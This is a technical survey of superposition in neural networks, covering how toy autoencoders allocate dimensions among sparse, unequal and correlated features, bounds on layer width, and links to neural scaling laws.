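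By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to ‖w_i‖⁴(1/C_i − 1). The loss is therefore a sum of separate terms, one per feature. Choosing the best length for each direction gives the marginal value of capacity:

2 ( (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2) )²

C_i appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. If the kurtosis k is above 3, the marginal value falls as capacity rises, so features can share dimensions. If k is below 3, the marginal value rises with capacity, so the model gives whole dimensions to the m features with the largest v_i and does not represent the rest. If k is exactly 3, the marginal value is constant, and equally important features can split the full budget in any way.

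Setting the marginal values of the shared features equal gives the solution

C_i = ( (k − 1)v_i/λ − 2 ) / (k − 3)

Any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The number λ is the same for every feature, and its value makes the capacities add up to m.

In one example, there are three dimensions and six features, each with a kurtosis of 9. A feature has this kurtosis if, for example, it is active on a ninth of inputs and takes the values −a and a equally often when active, or if it is active on a fifth of inputs and is uniform between −a and a when active. Five of the features have weight 1 and the sixth has weight V. As long as all six share the dimensions, the sixth has a capacity of 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3, and the other five divide the remaining capacity equally.

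| Weight of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The model drops the sixth feature when V is below 5/14, or about 0.36, and gives it its own dimension when V is above 20/11, or about 1.8. The loss differs more between features than these weights do, because dropping a feature adds (k − 1)v_i² to the loss. Dropping the sixth feature would add about 0.13 times as much loss as dropping one of the others at the lower threshold, and about 3.3 times as much at the upper one.

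Making all the features rarer widens the range in which they share, but mostly at the lower end. At a kurtosis of 30, the thresholds are 0.11 and 2.3. As kurtosis grows without limit, the lower threshold approaches 0, but the upper one never exceeds 2.5. In this model, sparsity can therefore keep even a very unimportant feature from being dropped, but it can't make a sufficiently important one share a dimension.

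By contrast, when Scherlis and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder with six features in three dimensions, the features shared dimensions even if one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The on-off example suggests why. In three antipodal pairs, a feature with importance V and its partner with importance 1 together add (V + 1)p² to the loss. Dropping the partner instead adds p, which is lower only if V is above 1/p − 1. At p = 0.01, the feature must be more than 99 times as important as its partner. With six features in five dimensions, the effect disappeared, presumably because the important feature can have its own dimension while two of the others form a pair.

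Shi and colleagues stress that the kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic objective with independent, mean-zero features, so it is not a general test for superposition. The rule about marginal values does carry over to other models.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found that when all features are equally important and equally sparse, the toy autoencoder tends to arrange them in a few specific shapes rather than spreading them out smoothly as sparsity increases. They trained it with 400 features and 30 dimensions and plotted the average number of dimensions per represented feature against sparsity. The curve had flat stretches at 1 and 1/2. The capacities of individual features clustered at several more fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

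| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps between unit directions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | 3/8 |

Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The definition of capacity gives the same answer. For a triangle it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and for a pentagon it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. (A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.)

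The tetrahedron, triangle and antipodal pair have no positive overlaps, so they cause no errors when only one feature is active. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and m antipodal pairs reach this limit. A model that stores more than two features per dimension must therefore have positive overlaps, which cause errors or require biases even when only one feature is active. This helps explain why the curve stays at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity.

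Elhage and colleagues compare the arrangement to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would spread out to minimise their energy. The toy model spreads out its feature directions similarly, but only positive overlaps add energy when one feature is active. The analogy isn't exact. For five points in three dimensions, the Thomson solution is two pyramids joined at a triangular base, which would give an average capacity of 3/5. In the toy model, the same arrangement gives three features a capacity of 2/3 and two a capacity of 1/2. This is because it consists of a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, which don't interfere with each other. Splitting the space like this limits how many features can interfere at once.

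The shapes also affect training. In a run that ended with every feature in an antipodal pair, the loss dropped suddenly as individual features jumped from one capacity to another. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains mathematically why models can pause or stop at such shapes. In two dimensions, regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, even if they leave out some of the features. A model can therefore settle on a pentagon when a polygon with more features would have a lower loss.

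Scherlis and colleagues proved that an arrangement uses the whole capacity budget exactly when its features divide into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces and each group is a tight frame. A tight frame is a set of vectors spread so evenly that their squared projections add up to the same total along every line in the subspace. Regular polygons and tetrahedra are examples, but so are many less regular sets of vectors.

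Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found the same structure in *Spectral Superposition* by studying the matrix WWᵀ, which stays the same however the features are numbered. When the model uses all its capacity, each feature direction must be an eigenvector of this matrix, so multiplying it by the matrix changes only its length. Features that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame, at right angles to features with other eigenvalues. A feature's capacity is its squared length divided by its eigenvalue.

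They also checked the premise in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to nearly the full width, though the fit was looser at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces. The theorem explains why the fractions come in orderly groups, but it doesn't predict which groups training will produce. It also doesn't fix the shape of each group, because tight frames can have several shapes unless they are simplices (the family that includes pairs, triangles and tetrahedra). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) places both results in frame theory, an older branch of mathematics that studies such sets of vectors.

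### Why other losses give other shapes

In the quadratic model, all features except the ignored and dedicated ones belong to one large group with little visible order, rather than to pairs or pentagons. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of grouping restricts.

In one large group, the features can divide the capacity in any proportion, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. The quadratic model's best solution already has this property, so the restriction does not make that solution worse. The toy autoencoder has to return each feature at roughly its original size, so it benefits from setting lengths more freely. Many small groups allow this because the model can scale each group separately, but the capacities in each group must then add up to a whole number. A feature in an antipodal pair with a partner of equal length has exactly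 half a dimension, whatever its importance, which is why the autoencoder's phase diagram has a large region where capacity stays near 1/2. In the quadratic model, capacity changes smoothly with importance.

The sign of the interference also matters when the model has a ReLU, because negative overlaps then add little to the loss. This favours opposite pairs and simplices. Without the ReLU, the quadratic loss squares every overlap, so opposite directions have no advantage over other arrangements with the same total squared overlap.

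Group size also affects how easy a network is to interpret. With small groups, one can choose the neuron axes so that each neuron responds to only a few features, but with one large group, most neurons respond to many features however one rotates the axes.

The activation function affects both how much a model gains from superposition and the shapes it forms. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube, and removes the biases. Cubing shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001, so it suppresses weak interference of either sign. The paper compares each model's loss with that of a model that always outputs zero. The improvement is at most proportional to pm if the directions are perpendicular or the decoder is linear. The best improvement is proportional to pm³ if the decoder is cubic, there are more than m³ equally important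 features, and p is below about 1/m³. For ten dimensions (m = 10), these improvements are 10p and 1,000p, ignoring constant factors.

### Features with unequal sparsity

Real features are not equally common. In the two-feature example, suppose that the first is active on a fraction p_1 of inputs and the second on a fraction p_2. Storing only the first now costs I p_2, and storing both costs (1 + I)p_1 p_2. Sharing is the better of the two when

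p_1 < I/(1 + I)

Whether a second feature should share a dimension depends on how often the feature already there is active. The second feature's own frequency cancels out, because making it rarer reduces the benefit of storing it and the number of collisions by the same factor. For example, a feature active on 60 percent of inputs shouldn't share with an equally important one active on 1 percent, because sharing adds 0.012 to the loss and dropping the rare feature adds only 0.010.

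The cancellation doesn't hold in more crowded arrangements. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five equally important features, each active on 5 percent of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. When they made it more common, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model dropped the rare feature.

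A rare feature does more harm in a pentagon than in a pair because of its effect on the other features. Four features can form two pairs at right angles to each other, with no positive overlaps. Adding a fifth pushes some of the four closer together, so they interfere with one another even when only one is active. This harm depends on how often the four common features occur, but the benefit of including the rare feature depends on how often it occurs itself.

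In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) gave each feature a different sparsity. None of the models with five features and two dimensions represented all five features, and many represented about three. Jain also trained models with 80 features and 20 dimensions and reported the overall size of each weight matrix. The square of that size is roughly the number of features represented.

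| How sparsity varied | Features represented, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Same for all features | 57 |
| More important features rarer | 44 |
| Equal importance, different sparsities | 41 |
| Random | 33 |
| More important features more common | 25 |

The differences among the unequal cases fit the formula above. The most important features are poorly suited to sharing a dimension when they are also the most common, and in that case they often received dedicated dimensions. When they were the rarest, every represented feature shared a dimension. It is harder to conclude that unequal sparsity itself reduces the number of features represented, because Jain doesn't show that the average sparsity was the same in every case.

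Jain was surprised that the models dropped the most common features when all features were equally important. Two readers suggested explanations: common features take up space that several rarer ones could use, and a bias can stand in for a feature that is nearly always present. A calculation supports both. Suppose one feature is always active, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model drops it and outputs the average of 0.5 instead, the loss is 0.083. Suppose two other features are each active on 30 percent of inputs, with values spread in the same way. The loss is 0.155 if the model drops both and 0.03 if it stores them as an antipodal pair. A spare dimension therefore reduces the loss by 0.125 if it stores the pair, but by only 0.083 if it stores the common feature.

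Among features that are all fairly rare, the preference is reversed. A bias does little to reduce the error from dropping one of them, so that error grows almost in proportion to how often the feature is active. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition* that, in toy models with thousands of features, the more frequent features were more likely to be represented and took up more space.

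## How many features a layer of given width can hold

Arrangements of features such as pairs and pentagons describe models with only a handful of features. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions and may represent millions of features, too many to analyze each overlap separately. Researchers instead treat interference as noise and study how its size depends on the width m, the number of features n, and the number of features active at once.

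### The smallest possible overlap

Suppose all n feature directions have length 1, and n exceeds m. The matrix W^T W then has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. It is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which makes it n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives

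average of (w_i · w_j)² ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this average, a result known as the Welch bound. Shi and colleagues point out that tight frames have the smallest possible average but that their individual overlaps can differ. For example, the pentagon's average squared overlap is 0.375, the minimum for five directions in a plane, but its largest squared overlap is 0.65.

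When features greatly outnumber the layer's m dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap between two features is close to 1/m. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with any m perpendicular axes sum to 1, so they average 1/m. Two unrelated feature directions overlap about as much as a direction and an arbitrary axis. In a wider layer, the same total of 1 is spread over more axes, so the average is smaller.

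The bound barely depends on the number of features. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap is 0.0009 for 10,000 features and 0.0010 for a million, so a typical overlap is about 0.03 in both cases. The number of active features matters much more, because their contributions to the interference add up. If k features are active with value 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference on another feature is typically about √(k/m). If all the overlaps have the same sign, it is about k/√m.

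### Reading back k active features

The width a layer needs depends on how later layers read the features and on which combinations of features they have to read correctly. The table leaves out constant factors and how the width depends on the permitted error.

| Decoder | Combinations it must handle | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | Every combination of k features | Nearly k² |
| One fixed linear map | Typical combinations of k features | k log n |
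| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of k features | k log(n/k) |

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves the first result. A width of about k² log n is enough, because random directions then have overlaps below ε/k, so k of them add up to an error of at most ε. The proof that no linear scheme does much better has to allow for readout directions that differ from the storage directions. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair in which the readout of one picks up the other. There are so many such pairs that some readout picks up at least 2k other features. At least k of these cause errors of the same sign, so activating those k together makes the total error too large. The resulting lower bound on the width is (k²/log k) log(n/k), for k up to about log n. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely reduces the width needed.

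Sparse optimisation searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example in which a layer stores red, green and blue as three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activations. Their totals are 1/3 and 7/3, so the search returns dark red, which is correct if at most two colours are ever active at once.

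There are approximately (n/k)^k ways to choose k features out of n, so specifying one choice takes about k log(n/k) bits. A dimension with limited precision can carry only a fixed number of bits, so the width needed is roughly proportional to k log(n/k).

The results for linear maps and sparse optimisation differ because they concern different decoders. Sparse optimisation solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a fixed linear map applies the same weights to every input. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width a linear map needs in the worst case, but only about doubles the width sparse optimisation needs.

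The worst case is also much harder than the typical case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers random feature directions and any one fixed set of k active features. Without other noise, every readout is within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For 100 active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for every combination by keeping every overlap below ε/k takes at least 38,000 dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds a similar gap for on-off features and a decoder with a single ReLU step. The decoder can identify up to about m/log n active features when they are chosen at random, but only about √m in the worst case.

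### From partial to full representation

These results give the width at which a good arrangement exists, but training may not find that arrangement, or may do better by dropping some features. Guo and colleagues tested this in *Emergent phases of superposition* by training the toy autoencoder at different widths on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Active features had values spread evenly between 0 and 2.

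Although the features were statistically identical, in narrow models they split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with lengths close to zero. Wider models represented more features, and by a width of 350 they represented all 10,000, or about 29 per dimension. Guo and colleagues call this a transition from partial to full representation, and it is continuous because the share of features represented rises smoothly to 1. Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition, since even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions.

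The transition comes from a trade-off between the loss from dropping a feature and the loss from interference. Let E be the average number of active features, so each is active with probability p = E/n. The average squared value of an active feature is 4/3 in this experiment. If the model drops a feature, it makes an error whenever that feature is active, so the expected loss from that feature is about 4p/3 regardless of width.

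If the model stores every feature, each one receives interference from about E others. Each squared overlap averages 1/m, so the average squared interference is about 4E/(3m). As in the pentagon, a negative bias suppresses the false outputs this causes but also weakens the features that are present, and longer directions only partly make up for that. According to Guo and colleagues, the best bias is about √(2 ln(n/E)) times the typical interference. The resulting loss per feature is about

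(2/3) p (E/m) ln(n/E)

Both costs are proportional to p, so p cancels when we compare them. Storing a feature appears worthwhile once m exceeds half of E ln(n/E). But this comparison leaves out the interference that the feature causes for all the others. If the model stores r features, only rp of them are active on average, and the total loss is about

(2/3) r p (rp/m) ln(1/p) + (4/3)(n − r) p

The first term grows with the square of r, so each additional feature costs more than the last. The total is lowest at r = m/(p ln(1/p)), which reaches n at the critical width

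m* = E ln(n/E)

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives 265, reasonably close to the experimental result. The formula's constant factor is less reliable than its dependence on E. The full version predicts that the critical width rises when active features vary more in value, but in the trained models it fell. But when Guo and colleagues varied E, the transitions lined up once they divided the width by E ln(n/E).

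The average loss per feature behaves differently on the two sides:

- **Well below the critical width,** most of the loss comes from dropped features. It is about 4E/(3n), so it doubles when E doubles and depends only weakly on the width.
- **Well above it,** the loss comes from interference and is about (2/3)(E²/(mn)) ln(n/E). It falls as 1/m and nearly quadruples when E doubles, because each feature is active twice as often and receives twice as much interference.

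The critical width grows in the same way as the width needed for sparse optimisation, even though the toy model's decoder takes only one ReLU step. This is possible because training minimises the average loss, which can stay low even if the model makes large errors on rare combinations of features.

### Unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues also made the activation probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^a. With 10,000 features, ten active on average, and a = 0.2, the most common feature is active about five times as often as the average one. As the width increased, the models represented common features first and rare ones last. Making the frequencies more unequal raised the critical width but lowered the loss.

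The model stores rare features last because a feature picks up interference from the others even when it is absent. As a feature becomes rarer, the benefit of storing it falls faster than the downside of suppressing this interference. Once stored, common features take up a larger share of the dimensions. They receive less interference, so they need a weaker negative bias. The loss falls because the model can give the most room to the features on which errors would occur most often.

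Features divide sharply into represented and dropped only when the exponent a is no more than about 1. When a = 2, the lengths of the directions decrease gradually from common to rare features.

Every feature in these models has the same weight in the loss, so common features matter more only because the model has more opportunities to get them wrong. In a trained network, a rare feature can matter a great deal when it occurs, and results based on frequency alone would then underestimate the value of storing it.

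### How the loss falls with width

Larger language models have lower losses, and the decrease roughly follows a power law, known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, suggest that superposition explains part of this decrease. They trained toy autoencoders with 1,000 or 10,240 features, usually with one active on average, and controlled superposition through weight decay. Strong ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, limited the models to roughly one feature per dimension. Negative weight decay, which pulls each direction towards length 1, made them store all the features.

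Suppose first that the model stores the m most common features perfectly and drops the rest. The loss is then the average squared value of an active feature times the total frequency of the dropped features. If p_i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and n much larger than m, we can approximate that total by an integral:

Σ_{i>m} 1/i^α ≈ ∫_m^∞ x^(−α) dx = m^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

The loss therefore falls as a power of the width with exponent α − 1. When α is 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by 13 percent. The measured exponents were close to α − 1 in the models that came nearest to this ideal case. The loss did not follow a power law when the frequencies did not follow one.

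If features also differed in importance, the sum would contain I_i p_i instead of p_i. Suppose importance grew with rank as i^β because rare features mattered more when present. The exponent would then be α − β − 1, so with α = 1.5 and β = 0.3 it would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. The scaling of the loss in this regime therefore depends on a combination of frequency and importance that nobody has measured for a real network.

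When the model stores all the features, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps between feature vectors, which average about 1/m in a layer of width m. Liu and colleagues trained models in this regime with three distributions of feature frequency. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 1.01 when frequency decreased exponentially with rank, 1.0 when it followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 when it decreased linearly. Doubling the width roughly halved the loss in each case.

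The 1/m rule fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have overlaps of the minimum size, so about m²/2 features can have small overlaps and the others have to overlap more. If those other features account for most of the loss, replacing m with m²/2 in the integral gives an exponent of 2(α − 1). The measured exponents were close to 1 for α up to about 1.5 and close to 2(α − 1) above that. Liu and colleagues describe this as an empirical pattern and can't predict exactly where the change occurs.

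Their results differ from those of Guo and colleagues in how the loss grows with the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found that it was roughly proportional to that number, whereas Guo and colleagues found nearly quadratic growth above the critical width. The settings were quite different, though. Liu and colleagues used only 1,000 features, with the frequency of feature i proportional to 1/i and no more than about seven features active on average, and they controlled the amount of superposition directly.

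### Measurements on open language models

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues studied four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction to be the matching row of the output matrix, which converts the last layer's activations into token scores. The models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most several thousand dimensions.

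They report four main measurements:

- **Lengths.** No token's direction had a length near zero, so the models represent every token.
- **Overlaps.** The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, although the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line.
- **Frequencies.** Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, which is in the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.
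- **Loss.** Across four text datasets, the part of the loss that depends on width fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

The fit to the loss is the most interesting result because, with a frequency exponent near 1, the loss would fall much more slowly if the models stored only the most common tokens. But the fit had 18 adjustable parameters, including a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. These constants represent loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as loss from the unpredictability of the text.

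The overlap measurement is weaker evidence, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. It is also not very surprising that every token has a direction, since the model has to be able to output all of them. Tokens are only a small part of what a language model represents, and the measurements cover only the output matrix. They don't show how the middle layers store features such as sarcasm or the topic of a passage.

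Wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses from representation and processing may fall at similar rates. They also cite other theories that predict a loss proportional to 1/m, including one in which many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. An exponent near 1 is therefore consistent with superposition but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

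Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the fits support an empirical connection but don't identify the mechanism. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. Such a test would provide much stronger evidence than another matching exponent.

### Later tests

Later work partly supports the account. Guo and colleagues cite *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) as further evidence from language models that loss falls as 1/m. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) obtained a different exponent when they trained smaller "student" models to reproduce the predictions of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024.

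Sarkar and Deka first estimated how many features the original model uses. In one middle layer, a sparse autoencoder used 28,665 latents, with about 218 active per token. The formula E ln(n/E) gives a critical width of 1,065, slightly more than the model's width. They trained five students with the same depth as the original and widths from 128 to 1,024. The KL divergence between the students' predictions and the original's fell steadily with width, from 1.32 to 0.59. A power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.47, about half of what the 1/m rule predicts.

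Five students are too few to determine the exponent. The power-law fit implies that a loss of 0.13 would remain at any width. Sarkar and Deka also fitted the losses using the estimated importance of the dropped features, and that fit implies a remaining loss of 0.62. Both fits explain more than 99 percent of the variance. The widest student had the same width and depth as the original, so in principle it could have copied the original exactly. Its loss of 0.59 is therefore probably due more to limited training than to a shortage of dimensions.

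The formula for the loss from dropped features ranked toy models better than it predicted their actual losses. Across 48 toy configurations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured losses, but the average error was 93.9 percent.

The estimated critical width also depends on the autoencoder. It had 32,768 latents, so the count of 28,665 may reflect the size of the dictionary more than the number of features in the model. The count has little effect on the estimate, because n appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling the count would raise the critical width by about 150. Doubling the number of active latents would raise it by about 760, and the number of active latents depends heavily on the sparsity penalty the experimenter chooses.

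## Correlated features in toy models: separated, aligned, merged or opposed

An antipodal pair fails only when both of its features are active. If the features are independent, their activation probabilities determine how often that happens. If they are correlated, we also need the co-activation probability q, the share of inputs on which both are active.

### Two features in one dimension

Consider again two equally important on-off features, one dimension, and a ReLU decoder without biases. Each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs. The model has three simple options:

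- **Keep one feature.** The average loss is p, as before.
- **Store an antipodal pair.** The squared errors add up to 2 whenever both features are active, so the average loss is 2q.
- **Merge the features.** Both have the same direction, with a weight of 1/√2 each, so each output is half the sum of the two features. If both are active, both outputs are correctly 1. If only one is active, both outputs are 1/2 and the squared errors add up to 1/2. This happens on a fraction 2(p − q) of inputs, so the average loss is p − q.

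The table gives these losses for p = 0.1.

| | Never together (q = 0) | Independent (q = 0.01) | Usually together (q = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antipodal pair | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Merge | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Merging has a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p − q < 2q, or q > p/3, meaning that each feature is active on more than a third of the inputs that contain the other. For independent features, q = p², so the condition becomes p > 1/3, which is where McGrath's "confused feature" arrangement becomes better than an antipodal pair. Letting the two opposite directions have different lengths lowers the antipodal pair's loss slightly and moves the crossover to about q = 0.37p.

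With biases, merging has a lower loss than keeping one feature exactly when q exceeds p², that is, when the features are positively correlated. This is because a bias reduces the loss from keeping one feature to p − p² but doesn't help the merged code. As before, leaving out the biases changes the result, and merging appears better whenever q is above 0, even if the features are independent.

Correlation also changes the rule for features of unequal importance and frequency. Suppose the first feature has importance 1, and the second has importance I and is active on a fraction p_2 of inputs. Keeping only the first costs I p_2, and an antipodal pair costs (1 + I)q, so the pair is better when

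q/p_2 < I/(1 + I)

The left side is the probability that the first feature is active when the second is. If the features are independent, this is the first feature's activation probability, as before. Two equally important features that are active on 60 percent and 1 percent of inputs shouldn't share a dimension if they are independent, but they should if the common feature is active on only a tenth of the inputs where the rare one is. Sharing then gives a loss of 0.002, compared with 0.010 for dropping the rare feature.

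For rare features, positive correlation can change the loss much more than negative correlation. If two independent features are each active with probability p = 0.01, they are active together on 0.01 percent of inputs. Making them mutually exclusive reduces the loss of an antipodal pair from 0.0002 to 0, while making them always occur together raises it to 0.02.

### Sets that always or never occur together

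Elhage and colleagues studied both extremes. They had in mind an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. In their correlated sets, the features are randomly either all zero or all active, with independent values between 0 and 1. In their anticorrelated sets, either all the features are zero or exactly one, chosen at random, is nonzero. So q equals p within a correlated set and 0 within an anticorrelated one. Features from real text mostly fall between these extremes.

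They first trained models with two dimensions and four features, grouped into two pairs. The models placed the features in each pair at right angles when they were correlated and in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated.

Counting collisions can explain both results. Two dimensions fit two antipodal pairs, so the remaining choice is which features to put opposite each other. The table gives the total loss for on-off features if each set is active on 10 percent of inputs, independently of the other.

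| | Opposite a feature from the same set | Opposite a feature from the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated sets | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Anticorrelated sets | 0 | 0.01 |

Two correlated features in opposite directions would cancel every time they occurred. If each is instead placed opposite a feature from the other set, the opposing features cancel only when both sets are active, which happens on 1 percent of inputs. The two correlated features are then at right angles, because they belong to different antipodal pairs. Anticorrelated features never occur together, so placing them opposite each other causes no errors.

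The same pattern appears in larger models. Elhage and colleagues trained one with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features. Within each set, the directions were nearly at right angles, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. When an input activates only one set, its features barely interfere with one another, even though the model stores twice as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues compare this to earlier work by Cheung and colleagues, who stored several complete networks in a single set of weights.

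If real networks do this too, researchers could study a narrow range of inputs as if there were no superposition, using simple tools such as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues doubt this would be enough to show that a model is safe, because that requires an explanation that holds for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

### Correlated features side by side

In two dimensions, three correlated pairs cannot be arranged so that every feature is at right angles to its partner and opposite a feature from another pair. Elhage and colleagues found that the six directions instead form a hexagon, with the features in each pair next to each other. They note that six independent features do not form this shape.

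A hexagon works for correlated pairs because the overlap between neighbours helps to reconstruct them. Suppose each direction has a squared length of 2/3 and there are no biases. Neighbours then have an overlap of 1/3, features two places apart have an overlap of −1/3, and opposite features have an overlap of −2/3. If both members of one pair have value 1, each member's output is 2/3 from itself plus 1/3 from its partner, which gives 1. For the nearest feature on either side of the pair, the contributions of 1/3 and −1/3 cancel. The remaining two features have negative readouts, which the ReLU sets to 0, so all six outputs are correct.

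This is constructive interference, and it depends on the correlation. If only one feature were active, its output would be 2/3 and each of its two neighbours would have a false output of 1/3.

The hexagon also preserves some of the difference between the two features in a pair. If their values are 1 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.8 and 0.6, with a false output of 0.2 for the stronger feature's other neighbour. The total squared error is 0.12, compared with 0.18 if the pair were merged and both outputs were 0.7.

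Elhage and colleagues report that correlated features go at right angles if there is room, side by side if there is less, and merge if there is too little for either. Shi and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone. In the example above, separate directions would not help if the two features always had equal values, because the merged code would already represent both exactly.

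### Collapse into principal components

When a pair merges, the model stores the shared component (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and discards the difference (x_1 − x_2)/√2. These are the principal components of the pair. If the two features always occur together and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then on inputs where they are active:

- the shared component has an average squared value of 0.583,
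- the difference has an average squared value of 0.083, and
- each feature has an average squared value of 0.333.

A dimension that stores the shared component captures seven-eighths of the pair's total squared size, while one that stores a single feature captures half. Without a bias, merging the two features adds 0.083 to the loss per active input. Dropping one feature or storing the two in opposite directions adds 0.333.

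Elhage and colleagues kept the three correlated pairs and two dimensions but varied how often the pairs were active, to see when models merge features. The boundaries in the table are approximate.

| Activation probability | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, with all six features separate |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
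| Above 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

As the features become denser, more inputs contain two or three active pairs, which the hexagon reconstructs poorly. Suppose two pairs are active and all four features have value 1. With the lengths used above, the hexagon gives the correct output for two of the four features and 0 for the other two, so the total squared error is 2. If all three pairs are merged and their directions are 120 degrees apart, the model outputs 0.5 for each of the four active features, and the error is 1. Among inputs with any active pair, about 5 percent have more than one when the activation probability is 0.05, and 27 percent do when it is 0.25. The hexagon's better accuracy on a single pair therefore matters less as density increases.

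Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies. Models tend towards superposition as features become sparser and towards principal components as features become more correlated, and they use a mixture when features are both sparse and correlated.

A narrower layer has a similar effect to denser features. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year, and trained autoencoders of different widths with and without a ReLU. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circular arrangement as the linear one. With six to ten dimensions, it stored the features as antipodal pairs. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and the circular arrangement disappeared. The change at six makes sense because 12 features in antipodal pairs need exactly six dimensions.

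The features in this experiment kept separate positions on the circle, whereas the correlated pairs in Elhage and colleagues' experiment collapsed onto single points. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the paired data, every principal component has substantial variance, so a model with too few dimensions has to discard components it would need to tell the members of a pair apart. In the cyclic data, a few components capture most of the structure, and two are enough to place all 12 features in order around a circle.

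No general theory predicts which arrangement a model will learn. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which analyses the toy model mathematically, leaves correlated data as an open problem. It suggests starting with data whose correlations form a sparse graph, so that each feature is directly linked to only a few others. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete account of when a model will use interference instead of filtering it out.

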